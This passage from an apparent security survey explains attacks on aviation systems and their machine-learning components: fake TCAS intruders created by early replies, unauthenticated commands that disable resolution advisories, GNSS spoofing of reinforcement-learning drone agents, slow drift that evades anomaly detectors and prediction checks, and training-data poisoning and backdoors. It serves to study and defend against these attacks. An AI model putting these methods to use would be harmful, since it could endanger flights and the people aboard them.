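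Designers could account for the possibility that an intruder is fake, but this would change few decisions. Using the penalties above, suppose that ignoring a real intruder would lead to a collision half the time, and that a climb would remove almost all the danger. The expected penalty for ignoring the intruder is then 5,000 units multiplied by the probability that it is real, compared with 20 for an advisory. The climb has the lower expected penalty whenever that probability is above 0.4%, so even a system 99% certain that the intruder was fake should tell the crew to climb. An attacker can exploit the fact that a system designed to prevent collisions will tolerate many false alarms.

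### ACAS Xu and its neural networks

ACAS Xu is the ACAS X variant for unmanned aircraft. Its well-known research version advises either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It selects advisories from a table indexed by the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each added quantity multiplies the number of entries, and the table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics.

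In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's costs. The training penalised some errors more than others, to keep the network from ranking a worse advisory above the best one in each state. The network needed only about a thousandth of the table's storage and performed much like the table in simulated encounters. A later version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each has about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 fit into about 2.4 megabytes.

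A network only approximates the table, so it may choose a different advisory in some states, particularly where two advisories have nearly equal scores. An attacker who controls the measured position could look for those states. Evasion attacks that work on images are less effective here because they combine tiny changes to many inputs, and the network has only five. Small networks are also easier to analyse, and ACAS Xu has become a standard test for formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a network mathematically.

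Compressing the original table into a neural network matters less for security than it may seem. An attacker who can fake an intruder aircraft on a collision course doesn't need the network to make a mistake, because the original table would also trigger a manoeuvre.

### What the false-intruder simulations measured

Ghazanfari and colleagues report that false inputs triggered spurious advisories in about 44% of simulated encounters, and in nearly 79% of those between 2,350 and 13,300 feet above the ground. Aircraft deviated by an average of about 590 feet. The survey gives these figures while discussing TCAS and ACAS X together, so readers could easily take them as a success rate against today's airliners.

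The same three figures come from *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), which tested ACAS X. The researchers ran the standard's published code in a simulator with 6,000 real flight trajectories. For each trajectory, a program searched for the false intruder that worked best. The 44% is the share of trajectories for which the search found a successful attack. A real attacker would have to choose a false intruder without first seeing how the alternatives turned out, and would probably succeed less often. However, a better search might find attacks that this one missed.

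A deviation of 590 feet uses up more than half of the 1,000 feet that controllers commonly keep between aircraft vertically. It would cause a collision only if another aircraft were in the wrong place, and that aircraft's own collision avoidance system would normally react too. The experiment also assumed that the attacker could get false replies accepted over the radio, which nobody had shown to be possible against a real unit as of 2020.

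*A View from the Cockpit* tested 30 Airbus A320 pilots in a flight simulator with attacks on TCAS, the ground proximity warning and the instrument landing system. The attacks had significant effects in all three scenarios. Ghazanfari and colleagues note that repeated false alerts have led crews to switch collision avoidance to standby or to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. An attacker who injects false aircraft could therefore cause crews to disable protection against real collisions.

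### Radio experiments on a certified TCAS unit

TCAS resisted earlier attacks because it measures distance by timing each reply. A genuine transponder waits for a fixed delay before answering, so an attacker who replies sooner can make a false aircraft appear closer than the attacker's transmitter. Each microsecond cut from the delay brings the false aircraft about 150 metres nearer. In one earlier attempt, the equipment took 606 milliseconds to respond, which was thousands of times too long.

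Longo and colleagues were the first to respond to TCAS interrogations quickly enough to make a false aircraft appear at a chosen distance and altitude, though they could not choose its direction. They supplied a certified TCAS II unit with the altitude and speed readings of an aircraft in flight and kept the radio signals inside a shielded enclosure. In 200 trials with a motionless false aircraft very near, the traffic advisory took up to 10 seconds to appear and the resolution advisory up to 20. In another 25 trials, a false aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles at 100 knots, and the displayed distance was typically within about 125 metres of the intended one.

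The second kind of attack switched resolution advisories off. Ground stations can lower an aircraft's TCAS sensitivity to reduce unnecessary advisories, for example on parallel approaches. The unit did not check who sent the command and applied it immediately in every trial. The crew would still have received traffic advisories, and the cockpit display showed the change of mode, so an attentive pilot could have noticed it. The setting lapses after a few minutes unless someone renews it.

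With the delay the researchers achieved, they could make the false aircraft appear at zero distance only if the transmitter was within about 4.2 km of the victim. They calculated that an aircraft at cruising speed would cross that distance in 16 seconds, long enough to trigger a resolution advisory about 80% of the time. But an airliner at 35,000 feet is more than 10 km above a transmitter on the ground, so the realistic targets would be aircraft arriving or departing at low altitude, which fly more slowly and stay within range for longer. Faster equipment could extend the range to at most about 19 km.

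Outside the laboratory, an attacker would also have to deal with other aircraft using the same frequencies, produce a strong enough signal, and know the target's precise position and movement. The enclosure removed the first two problems, and the test system solved the third. These requirements apply mainly to creating a false aircraft. Switching off advisories is much easier, and the researchers judged it would take little expertise.

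The manufacturers the researchers contacted accepted the findings but planned no changes of their own, because any unit that follows the standard has the same weaknesses. The researchers did not release the attack code.

### CISA's advisory and the alerts near Washington

On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) released an advisory on both attacks, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. It covers TCAS II version 7.1, the current global standard, and all earlier versions.

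| Weakness | Conditions the advisory gives | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| False aircraft | Attacker within radio range, with custom equipment that responds very quickly | None available |
| Advisories switched off | Attacker within radio range, posing as a ground station; aircraft has an older transponder | A transponder that meets the newer standard, or ACAS X |

CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting either weakness and called them "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting". It also described both as highly complex to attack, which is hard to reconcile with CISA's own scoring. That scoring rates the complexity of switching off collision avoidance advisories as low, and gives that weakness the higher severity score, 7.1 out of 10 compared with 6.0.

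ACAS X fixes only one of these two weaknesses. Its draft standards left the sensitivity setting out of the calculations, so a false command to change that setting would not affect its advice. It still accepts unauthenticated replies, the weakness tested in the 2020 simulations. Longo and colleagues also expect TCAS to remain in use for decades.

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, aircraft approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received alerts over about three hours about an aircraft that nobody could see. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and from the messages that aircraft broadcast during a resolution advisory. It identifies eight aircraft that received resolution advisories and two more that received only traffic advisories. Three of the crews abandoned their approaches.

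The intruder appeared at the same altitude in nearly every message, typically about 370 metres from the aircraft, and crews received advisories to descend. No crew saw it, although the weather was good enough for visual approaches, and controllers reported nothing on radar. A fault on board is very unlikely, since the affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021. The reported distances are also inconsistent with a single stationary aircraft. A transmitter on the ground that replied too early could explain all of these observations.

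*Unknown Target* argues, contrary to CISA's assessment, that the incident was consistent with a deliberate attack. It presents good evidence that the replies were false but weak evidence of hostile intent. It cites a letter in which members of a House committee wrote that the FAA had traced the interference to counter-drone equipment that the US Secret Service was operating near the approach path. Such equipment might have produced the replies by accident or as part of its normal operation, and neither would mean that the operator was attacking airliners.

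The researchers also built a simpler attack that imitates an older type of transponder. In a shielded enclosure, it made replies appear 1.9 km closer than their source. The experiment used avionics test equipment, not a TCAS unit issuing advisories, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The incident shows that false replies can probably trigger advisories outside a laboratory, near a busy airport and at low altitude. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone doing this to harm an airliner.

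### Checking the other aircraft's replies

Individual airlines could add some defences on their own. *On a Collision Course* describes two checks as the most practical. The first measures the vertical angle of the incoming signal, which is suspicious if it arrives from below when the reported aircraft is supposed to be above. The second uses the Doppler effect, the change in frequency caused by movement. If an intruder's reported distance shrinks by 100 metres every second, the frequency of its signal should show the same closing speed. An attacker on the ground would have to imitate that shift as well as the timing.

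Authentication would be a stronger defence, but TCAS must accept any correctly addressed message, including those from old transponders that cannot authenticate. A forger could pretend to have an old transponder, as with ADS-B. If TCAS rejected old transponders, it would no longer protect against collisions with the real aircraft that carry them.

False advisories also happen without an attacker. As Ghazanfari and colleagues note, the FAA acknowledges in its guidance that an aircraft may briefly track itself as a threat. It tells crews to report such events. Telling a fault from an attack takes several reports from the same place. *Unknown Target* presents a method for estimating a transmitter's location by combining the messages aircraft broadcast during resolution advisories. In simulations, its typical error was 855 metres. Applied to the Washington incident, it narrowed the likely source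 to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres after two encounters. The method assumes a single stationary transmitter, and its estimates spread out when that assumption is wrong. It could help police find the source within an hour, but not in time to help the first crews affected.

### Reinforcement learning for keeping drones apart

Collision avoidance is the last of three layers in ICAO's scheme for keeping aircraft apart. Planners first arrange flights so their routes do not conflict. During the flight, a controller or a program keeps aircraft separated, and collision avoidance acts only if that fails. Researchers want to automate in-flight separation for drones and air taxis because there may be too many for human controllers to manage.

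Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the agent observes the situation, acts and receives a reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward as large as possible:

*r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

The discount *γ* is slightly below one, so earlier rewards count for more than later ones. ACAS X also minimises a long-run cost, but its designers write down the probabilities and calculate the lowest-cost actions from them. A reinforcement learning agent instead estimates the value of each action from experience, which makes it a learned component.

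*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a drone flying to a destination past moving obstacles, which may be other drones. The agent controlling the drone observes the direction and distance to the destination and to the nearest obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity. The drone's path follows a flow like that of water moving around a rock toward a drain, and the agent's actions adjust the shape of that flow. The agent loses reward for planning a point inside an obstacle or its buffer zone, and gains reward for taking a short route.

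The obstacle's position arrives by ADS-B, and in a related experiment by the same group the drone gets its own position from GNSS. If spoofing shifts the drone's own position by an error *e*, the agent computes

*observed relative position = true relative position − e*

Suppose another drone is 200 metres ahead and the two are closing at 20 metres per second. If a spoofer shifts the agent's estimated position back by 150 metres, the gap appears to be 350 metres and the time before they meet appears to be 17.5 seconds instead of 10. The agent may then keep to the short route, which would be the right choice if the gap were 350 metres. This is an evasion attack because the spoofer changes the agent's input and leaves its policy unaltered.

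Spoofing GNSS from a single antenna would make drones hundreds of metres apart all seem to be in one place, so each agent would try to avoid neighbours that are nowhere near it. This follows from how GNSS and these agents work, but neither of the experiments below tested it.

### Training agents on false observations

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, trained an agent on observations altered by gradient-based evasion attacks, weak ones first and stronger ones later. Training on strong attacks can make an agent forget what it learned before, so the researchers monitored a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

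*δ = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*

Here *Q* is the agent's estimate of future reward. The error *δ* is large when the reward and the new situation differ from what the agent expected. Each stage of training kept the spread of these errors close to that of the previous stage, so the agent adapted to a stronger attack without completely revising its estimates.

They then tested the agent against GNSS spoofing, which was not part of its training. Under fixed spoofing, it completed 99% to 100% of its missions at all the traffic densities tested, while the best of the existing robust methods completed 20% to 24%. An agent with no protection did better than the existing robust methods but much worse than the new agent. Robust training had made the older agents worse at handling an attack they were not trained for, so the label "robust" means little unless the developer names the attack. Against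 spoofing that lured the drone toward obstacles, the new agent earned the highest rewards and typically needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative.

Panda and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attack can reduce the agent's performance, provided the attack keeps the agent's errors close to those from the last stage of training. But an attacker can choose an attack that doesn't meet this condition.

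The policy-switching experiment keeps several agents ready. To produce them, Panda and Guo trained each agent against an opponent that controlled part of its actions:

*action = (1 − α) · agent's choice + α · opponent's choice*

A larger *α* gives a more cautious policy, which may perform better under attack but worse in normal conditions. A second program selects among the policies during the flight using discounted Thompson sampling. It keeps a record of how often each policy has worked, draws a random estimate from each record and uses the policy with the highest draw. Policies with little history are therefore still tried occasionally. Older results gradually lose weight. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a result from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as a new one.

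A program that switches between policies produced shorter paths and more flights without conflicts than robust methods that stick to one policy, under both gradient-based attacks and spoofing. The advantage is greatest when an attack lasts long enough for the program to learn which policy works. A drone with ten seconds to avoid another has little time to experiment, and an attacker could change methods whenever the drone adapts.

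The switching program also measures an attack's success by how far it has shifted the agent's value estimates. A false position that drifts slowly and stays plausible might shift them too little to trigger a switch. ACAS X is vulnerable to consistent false data for a similar reason. A separate test would be needed to show whether slow drift defeats the switching method.

### What the drone simulations leave out

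In both experiments, the simulated drone's next position is its old position plus velocity multiplied by time. Gusts can push a real drone off course, and its motors respond with a delay. The simulated obstacles follow fixed paths, whereas another drone with its own agent would react. Two agents reacting to false data could steer into each other. Real ADS-B messages also arrive late or go missing.

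The simulation leaves out some things that would make the attacks harder. The simulated spoofer can change the drone's position data without first taking over a real receiver, which might lose the signal or show a suspicious jump. The agents also have no camera or radar to check whether the other drone is at its reported position.

The researchers also did not give the drone a separate collision avoidance system, so a failed mission in the simulator would not necessarily mean a collision in the air. How much such a system would help depends on where it gets its data. One that measures distance by exchanging signals, as TCAS does, would not share an error in the drone's GNSS position, but a cheaper one that relied on the same GNSS and ADS-B data as the agent would have the same error at the same time.

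## Manipulating traffic forecasts, maintenance predictions and anomaly detectors

Some aviation models take a sequence of records as input instead of a single image or encounter. Traffic planners use them to forecast congestion, engineers use them to estimate how long an engine will last, and researchers have built them to detect forged ADS-B messages. People usually have minutes or days to question the output, but a false record can keep affecting it long after the record arrives because it remains part of the input sequence.

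### Forecasts of traffic and delay

Flow forecasts such as SMART's use flight plans, aircraft positions and weather to predict where demand will exceed capacity, so planners can delay or reroute flights. Delay forecasts use similar data to estimate how late each flight will be.

An attacker could raise predicted demand by restoring a cancelled flight in a schedule feed, or lower it by deleting a flight plan. Delaying a feed can also distort the forecast. If a storm moves at 50 km/h and an attacker holds back the weather feed for 30 minutes, the model places the storm 25 km from its actual position.

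Suppose an airport can accept 60 arrivals an hour and airlines have scheduled 50. A false storm forecast leads planners to cut the rate to 30 for two hours. The backlog grows by 20 flights an hour to 40, then shrinks by 10 an hour, so it takes another four hours to clear. The total delay is

*½ × 40 flights × 6 hours = 120 flight-hours*

If someone notices the error after half an hour, the backlog is only 10 flights and takes another hour to clear, so the total delay is 7.5 flight-hours. In this simple model, total delay grows with the square of the time the false data goes unnoticed.

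Hiding a real storm is worse. With the same numbers, the 40 waiting flights would be in the air, burning fuel in holding patterns or diverting to other airports. Controllers would have more aircraft to manage in less usable airspace, but they could still slow or hold aircraft and refuse more traffic. Two aircraft would come too close only if something else also went wrong, such as an overloaded controller missing a conflict.

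No one appears to have published an experimental attack on an air traffic flow or flight-delay forecaster. The closest evidence is from road traffic, where *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) presents a method for biasing a whole city's forecast by altering data from selected places, such as roadside sensors. The best road models pass information between connected roads, which makes them more accurate but also lets a false reading affect forecasts elsewhere. Airspace sectors are connected in a similar way.

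*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* (2021) uses model extraction to copy a road traffic forecaster, then uses the copy to calculate false inputs for the original. Aviation data is easier to check than road data because each flight has an identity and usually a flight plan, whereas a road sensor only counts cars.

### Predictions of remaining engine life

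A maintenance model estimates an engine's remaining useful life from measurements such as temperature, pressure and rotation speed. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) describes an arrangement in which the aircraft stores its readings and sends them to the ground in batches. A system on the ground alerts the engine's manufacturer when the estimate falls below a limit. An estimate that is too low leads to unnecessary work and lost flying time, while one that is too high may delay maintenance until the engine fails.

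Most experiments use C-MAPSS, a public NASA dataset of simulated engines. According to *DODEM* (2023), it has four parts of increasing difficulty and includes 21 sensor measurements for each operating cycle. The training records run until the engine fails. The test records stop earlier, and the model has to predict how many cycles remain. Researchers usually report the root mean square error (RMSE):

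*RMSE = √(average of (predicted life − actual life)²)*

Without an attack, a model in *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 13.28 cycles on the simplest part. RMSE gives large errors extra weight because it squares each error.

Mode and colleagues altered only three of the 21 sensors, by 0.01% to 0.05%, from cycle 130 until the end of each engine's life. The RMSE of their most accurate network rose from 5.36 to 43.8 cycles, and that of another type of network rose from 7.50 to 139.15. The percentages understate how large the changes were for the model, because a temperature may shift by only a small fraction of its value as an engine wears.

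A smaller error could be more dangerous if it is more believable. On one engine, the less accurate network predicted a longer remaining life than it had predicted when the engine was new, which an engineer would probably question. The other network predicted about 200 cycles when fewer than 100 remained, which an engineer might accept as good news. False data lasting only 20 cycles distorted the predictions for more than 45 cycles because the altered records remained in the recent history that the network used.

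Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, applied the gradient methods already described for images to sensor data. They allowed each sensor value to change by up to 0.3 after normalisation, which puts all the sensors on a common scale. A single gradient step raised the RMSE of three networks by 194% to 234%. Repeated steps raised it by 394% to 451%, leaving typical errors of roughly 31 to 39 cycles. Mode and Hoque call the changes stealthy, but if the scale ran from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.3 would be almost a third of a sensor's range.

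In a black-box attack, changes calculated on one network and then used on another raised the second network's RMSE from 5.77 to 24.12 cycles.

Both experiments changed stored data, on the assumption that an attacker could attach a device to the aircraft's internal data network. Neither tested this on an aircraft. Mode and colleagues argue that an attacker with that access might target a maintenance forecast because a direct attack on flight systems is more likely to set off an alarm, while small changes to engine readings can stay within each sensor's normal limits.

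### Checking predictions against physics

A limit on each sensor reading doesn't account for how an engine ages. Without a repair, remaining life cannot rise, and it should fall by no more than one cycle per cycle flown. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses this rule to check the model's predictions. If earlier predictions imply that an engine should now have 80 cycles left, a new prediction of 15 or 140 goes to a person for review. The check allows some disagreement because predictions fluctuate even without tampering.

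The defence was first tested on C-MAPSS against one fixed pattern of sensor changes that works on many engines, so the attacker does not have to calculate a new one each time. The pattern shifted predictions by 65.3 cycles on average and made many healthy engines appear to need immediate maintenance. In a second test, the attacker knew how each defence worked and chose changes to stay below its alarm threshold. The table gives the share of 30-cycle records from healthy engines for which each attack produced a false maintenance order.

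| Defence | Fixed attack | Attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Detector of unusual sensor readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Review when the model is uncertain | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Check against earlier predictions | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector of unusual readings appeared perfect in the first test but failed half the time in the second. Its threshold limits how unusual the readings can be, but doesn't directly limit the error in the prediction. The check against earlier predictions limits the prediction itself. This check sent 2.7% of genuine records for review and prevented a single false reading from making a failing engine look healthy.

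An attacker can get around much of this protection by moving the estimate a little at a time, because each prediction that passes the check becomes part of the history used to judge the next one. When an idealised attacker did this continually, 63.8% of the records from healthy engines still led to a false maintenance order. The check needs a reference that the attacker cannot gradually shift, such as a physical inspection.

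Attackers might also corrupt the records used for training. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found that earlier work on training engine-life models across several organisations assumed that no participating organisation would deliberately poison the model.

### Inspections that do not depend on the model

*Predictive Maintenance* presents its model as a supplement to fixed-interval maintenance, which limits what an attacker can hide. Mechanics inspect the inside of engines with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube, to look for cracked, burned or worn blades. They check the oil system for metal particles, a sign of wear in bearings and gears. Airlines also replace certain rotating parts after a set number of flights, even if the parts look sound and the model predicts a long life.

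Suppose damage becomes visible 600 flight hours before a part fails. Inspectors check the part every 250 hours, and each inspection has an 80% chance of finding the damage. At least two inspections fall within the 600 hours, so if their results are independent, the chance of missing the damage is no more than 4%. If the airline trusts the model enough to extend the interval to 500 hours, only one inspection is certain to fall within the 600 hours, and the chance of missing the damage could be as high as 20%.

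If a fault develops between inspections, crews may still get a warning from the engine alerting system, which Habler and colleagues describe as displaying engine measurements and faults in the cockpit. Altering data after it leaves the aircraft would not affect that display. But a device on the aircraft's internal network might alter the readings for both the display and the maintenance model, depending on where it was connected.

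### Detectors that learn normal flights

A learned ADS-B detector reads aircraft broadcasts, or the radio signals that carry them, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A controller, technician or crew then decides what to do. If the detector misses an attack, a false aircraft stays on the display. A false alarm could be worse if the software removed suspicious tracks automatically, because it would hide a real aircraft.

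One common design learns only from legitimate flights. Habler and Shabtai (2017), in *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages*, trained a separate network for each of six routes. The first half of the network compresses 15 consecutive messages into a short list of numbers, and the second half tries to rebuild the messages from it. The network learns which positions, speeds and altitudes normally go together, so it rebuilds familiar sequences more accurately than strange ones. The anomaly score adds up the differences:

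*score = Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ))*

Here *xᵢ* is the list of values from message *i*, and *x̂ᵢ* is its reconstruction. The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, so a perfect reconstruction adds nothing to the score.

Habler and Shabtai set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the scores from legitimate flights fell below it, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The measured rates were between 4% and 6% on nearly every route. They also inserted false data into recordings of real flights. The detector flagged 97% to 99% of the affected sequences when the false messages had random values or came from another route, but 37% to 65% when only the altitude drifted.

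Each message added another 400 feet to the altitude error, so by the third message the error exceeded the usual 1,000-foot vertical separation. The first alarm came after an average of 26 to 37 messages, depending on the route and the direction of the drift, when the reported altitude was wrong by more than 10,000 feet. Eight years later, *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) still describes gradual changes as a weakness of this kind of network.

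Requiring 15 alarms in a row reduced false alarms to between 0.05% and 1.28%, and the detector still caught every inserted attack, though detection took longer. An attacker who knows the rule can also avoid detection by keeping just one sequence in every 15 below the threshold.

Other detectors analyze the traffic in a whole region. *VizADS-B* (2019) converts messages from many aircraft into a series of images and looks for unusual ones. It could run as an application on a server for electronic flight bags, the tablets on which crews keep charts and manuals, without changes to ADS-B. *Analyzing Sequences of Airspace States to Detect Anomalous Traffic Conditions* tested a regional detector on artificial attacks and on a real flight that had left its planned route. The detector flagged the flight, which is encouraging, but aircraft also leave their routes for legitimate reasons, so unusual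 data need not be false.

### Classifiers of radio signals

Another approach examines the radio signal rather than whether the flight makes sense. In *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ying, Mazer and colleagues trained a network on labelled signals from real aircraft and from their own transmitter. It detected 99.34% of the false messages and wrongly flagged 0.43% of the genuine ones. A second network identified, with 96.66% accuracy, which of 238 aircraft had sent a message, so it could detect when one aircraft used another's address.

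The high detection rate depended on training the network on the same kinds of attack it was tested on. A network trained only on invented aircraft detected 0.30% of attacks that replayed recorded radio signals. Training on all three kinds of attack raised this to 98.34%, but a real attacker could use a kind that was not in the training data.

The data collection may also have made the task too easy. The researchers recorded genuine messages outdoors and false ones through a cable or in a shielded chamber, so the network could have learned partly to tell the two settings apart instead of recognising the transmitter. A fairer test would record both kinds of message at the same ground station.

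Ahmed et al. (2025), in *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection*, report 98% accuracy for the best of their three classifiers. In their review of other studies, they criticise several for using small datasets or simulated attacks, and mention an attack that poisons a detector's training data.

### When the attacker adapts to the detector

An attacker who knows a detector can treat its threshold as a limit to work within:

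*maximise the error in the reported track, subject to score ≤ threshold*

An attacker with white-box access to a reconstruction detector can use its gradients to find false messages that the network reconstructs well enough to pass as normal. Researchers have fooled several learned ADS-B detectors this way, and some of the altered messages also worked against models they were not designed for. The researchers altered recorded data and did not send the messages by radio to a working ground station.

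A signal classifier would be harder to fool this way, because the attacker has to control the signal as it arrives at the receiver, after the transmitter and the path through the air have changed it. Ying and colleagues tested attackers who imitated the frequency shift of a moving aircraft, but not attackers who optimised their signals against the trained network. Their 99.34% result was therefore measured against fixed attacks, as were the results in the first column of the engine table.

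### Why most alarms would be false

Even if nobody tries to evade them, ADS-B detectors have the same problem as transmitter fingerprinting on voice radio: real attacks are rare. Suppose a system examines one million track segments a day and ten of them are attacks. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine segments. On an average day it produces

*true alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9*

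*false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000*

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. At five minutes each, investigating all the alarms would take 84 hours a day, or ten to eleven people working eight-hour shifts.

The published detectors would do worse. A false-alarm rate of 0.43% would produce about 4,300 false alarms a day, and a rate of 5% would produce 50,000. Accuracy is also a misleading measure here, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of the segments correctly, which is better than 98%.

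A higher detection rate hardly helps, because catching all ten attacks adds one true alarm and removes no false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%. Confirming such a low rate would require testing the detector on hundreds of thousands of genuine segments without a single false alarm.

A second, independent source changes the result much more. Suppose a comparison with radar confirms 95% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 8.6 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain each day, so nearly half would be real, and one person could investigate them all in under two hours. However, the two checks together would catch slightly fewer attacks, 85.5% instead of 90%.

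This calculation works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If a problem such as a bad clock at a ground station made both checks wrong in 30% of the false alarms, about 300 false alarms would remain, and only about 3% of the remaining alarms would be real. Two neural networks reading the same ADS-B messages could easily share mistakes. Radar, multilateration and flight plans add new information, although multilateration, like ADS-B, may depend on GNSS time.

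*Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* (2022) uses explicit rules to compare ADS-B tracks with radar readings and flight reports. Its tests in a simulated airspace mainly measured whether the checks could run fast enough, and it calls for work to speed them up. A system that can compare every track with radar fast enough should do so, because if it checks only the tracks flagged by a learned detector, an attacker who evades the detector also avoids the radar check.

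The base rate also varies by place. In a region where GNSS spoofing affects 1% of segments, a detector that catches 90% of those segments and falsely flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 9,000 true alarms and 990 false ones per million segments. About nine in ten alarms would correctly identify false positions, but nearly all of those positions would come from spoofed receivers, not forged aircraft.

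## Poisoned training data, backdoors and altered models

An attacker who changes a model itself, instead of its inputs, may need only one intrusion, and the effect lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. Experiments in several fields show that such a change can be hard to notice. The aviation experiments cover only drone landing images and simulated engines. There appears to be no public case of anyone deliberately poisoning an aviation model in service.

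### Who can change a model, from data collection to update

The example in the table is a model that predicts arrival delays from aircraft tracks, schedules and weather. The last column lists people whose access would let them interfere, whether or not they have a motive.

| Stage | What happens | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Receivers and airline systems record flights | Someone with a transmitter, the owner of a receiver, staff at a data supplier |
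| Labelling | People or programs attach the right answer, such as the actual delay and its cause | Labelling contractors, anyone who can edit the labelling program |
| Training | Developers fit the parameters, often starting from someone else's model | The developers' own staff, the publisher of the earlier model, partners in shared training |
| Storage | Developers keep the finished model in a file on a server | Anyone with write access to the server |
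| Installation | Engineers convert the file for the target computer and load it | The company that integrates the system, maintenance staff, an intruder on the update server |
| Update | Developers retrain on newer records and repeat the earlier stages | All of these people, and anyone who can influence the model's live inputs |

Organisations usually guard their original training data well, as *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) points out, but outsiders can also tamper with the data used for retraining. If a model is retrained on inputs it received in use, an attacker can poison the next version through those inputs, without entering the developers' network or knowing anything about the model. The attacker has only partial control, however, because the developers decide which records to keep and when to retrain.

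### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Poisoning is less direct than an evasion attack. The attacker chooses some data, the developer trains on them, and only the resulting model shows whether the attack worked:

*maximise over P: A(θ\*), where θ\* = argmin over θ of Σ L(f_θ(x), y), summed over D and P*

*D* is the genuine data, *P* is the attacker's data, and *A* measures how well the trained model achieves the attacker's goal. The inner problem is ordinary training. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) formulates attacks on road-transport models this way, where the attacker's goal is to produce a particular altered model.

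An exact solution is usually impractical because testing each candidate poison set *P* takes a complete training run, but attackers don't need one. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presents two attacks on linear regression, one based on optimisation and a fast statistical one. The statistical attack needs little knowledge of the training process, so keeping the training method secret is weak protection.

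For the simplest possible model, which always predicts the average, the arithmetic is exact. Take 10,000 delay records that average 10 minutes. An attacker replaces 100 typical records, or 1% of them, with values of 110 minutes, and the mean rises to 11. In general,

*shift in the mean = fraction replaced × (false value − original mean)*

A rare condition, such as fog with one runway closed, might account for only 50 of the records, also averaging 10 minutes. Changing five of those values to 110 minutes raises the mean for that condition to 20 minutes, twice the true value. The five altered records are 10% of the records for that condition but only 0.05% of the archive. They raise the overall mean by three seconds, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy would see nothing wrong.

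The damage depends on the share of false records among those the model relies on for a given situation, not on their share of the whole archive. A neural network also depends heavily on each example where it has few, even though it does not keep a separate average for each condition. Rare conditions are also hard to test, because a test set of 2,000 records drawn from this archive would contain only about ten from fog with a closed runway. In aviation, a wrong prediction does most harm during unusual weather, engine faults and emergencies, all of which are rare.

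### General degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, notes that an outside company hired to train a model could not use poisoning that lowers the model's overall performance, because the customer would reject the model during validation. The survey also describes "sponge" poisoning, which slows a model without making it less accurate, so a test of response time would detect it but an accuracy test would not.

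The false fog records are an example of targeted poisoning. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and labels those examples with the wrong answer. Training reduces the loss on both the clean and the altered examples, so the model learns the right answer for ordinary inputs and the attacker's answer for inputs that contain the trigger.

*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector. A yellow square on a stop sign made the network identify it as a speed-limit sign, but the network's average accuracy on ordinary images was comparable to that of a network without the backdoor, and high enough to pass validation. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared backdoors with wrong labels on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Wrong labels visibly reduced accuracy, whereas the backdoors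 worked on 96.7% to 100% of images containing the trigger and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.3 percentage points.

An attacker can poison training data without falsifying any labels. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) trained a driving program to imitate an expert and added a small red patch to some of the images in which the expert accelerated. The labels were still correct, so checking them would not have revealed a mistake. With 2.31% of the dataset altered, the patch controlled the program almost every time. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), attacks with wrong labels are generally easier to detect because the label disagrees with the data.

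Other fields give a rough idea of how much poison a backdoor needs:

- Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, report success with 10% poisoning on models that find faults in electrical networks.
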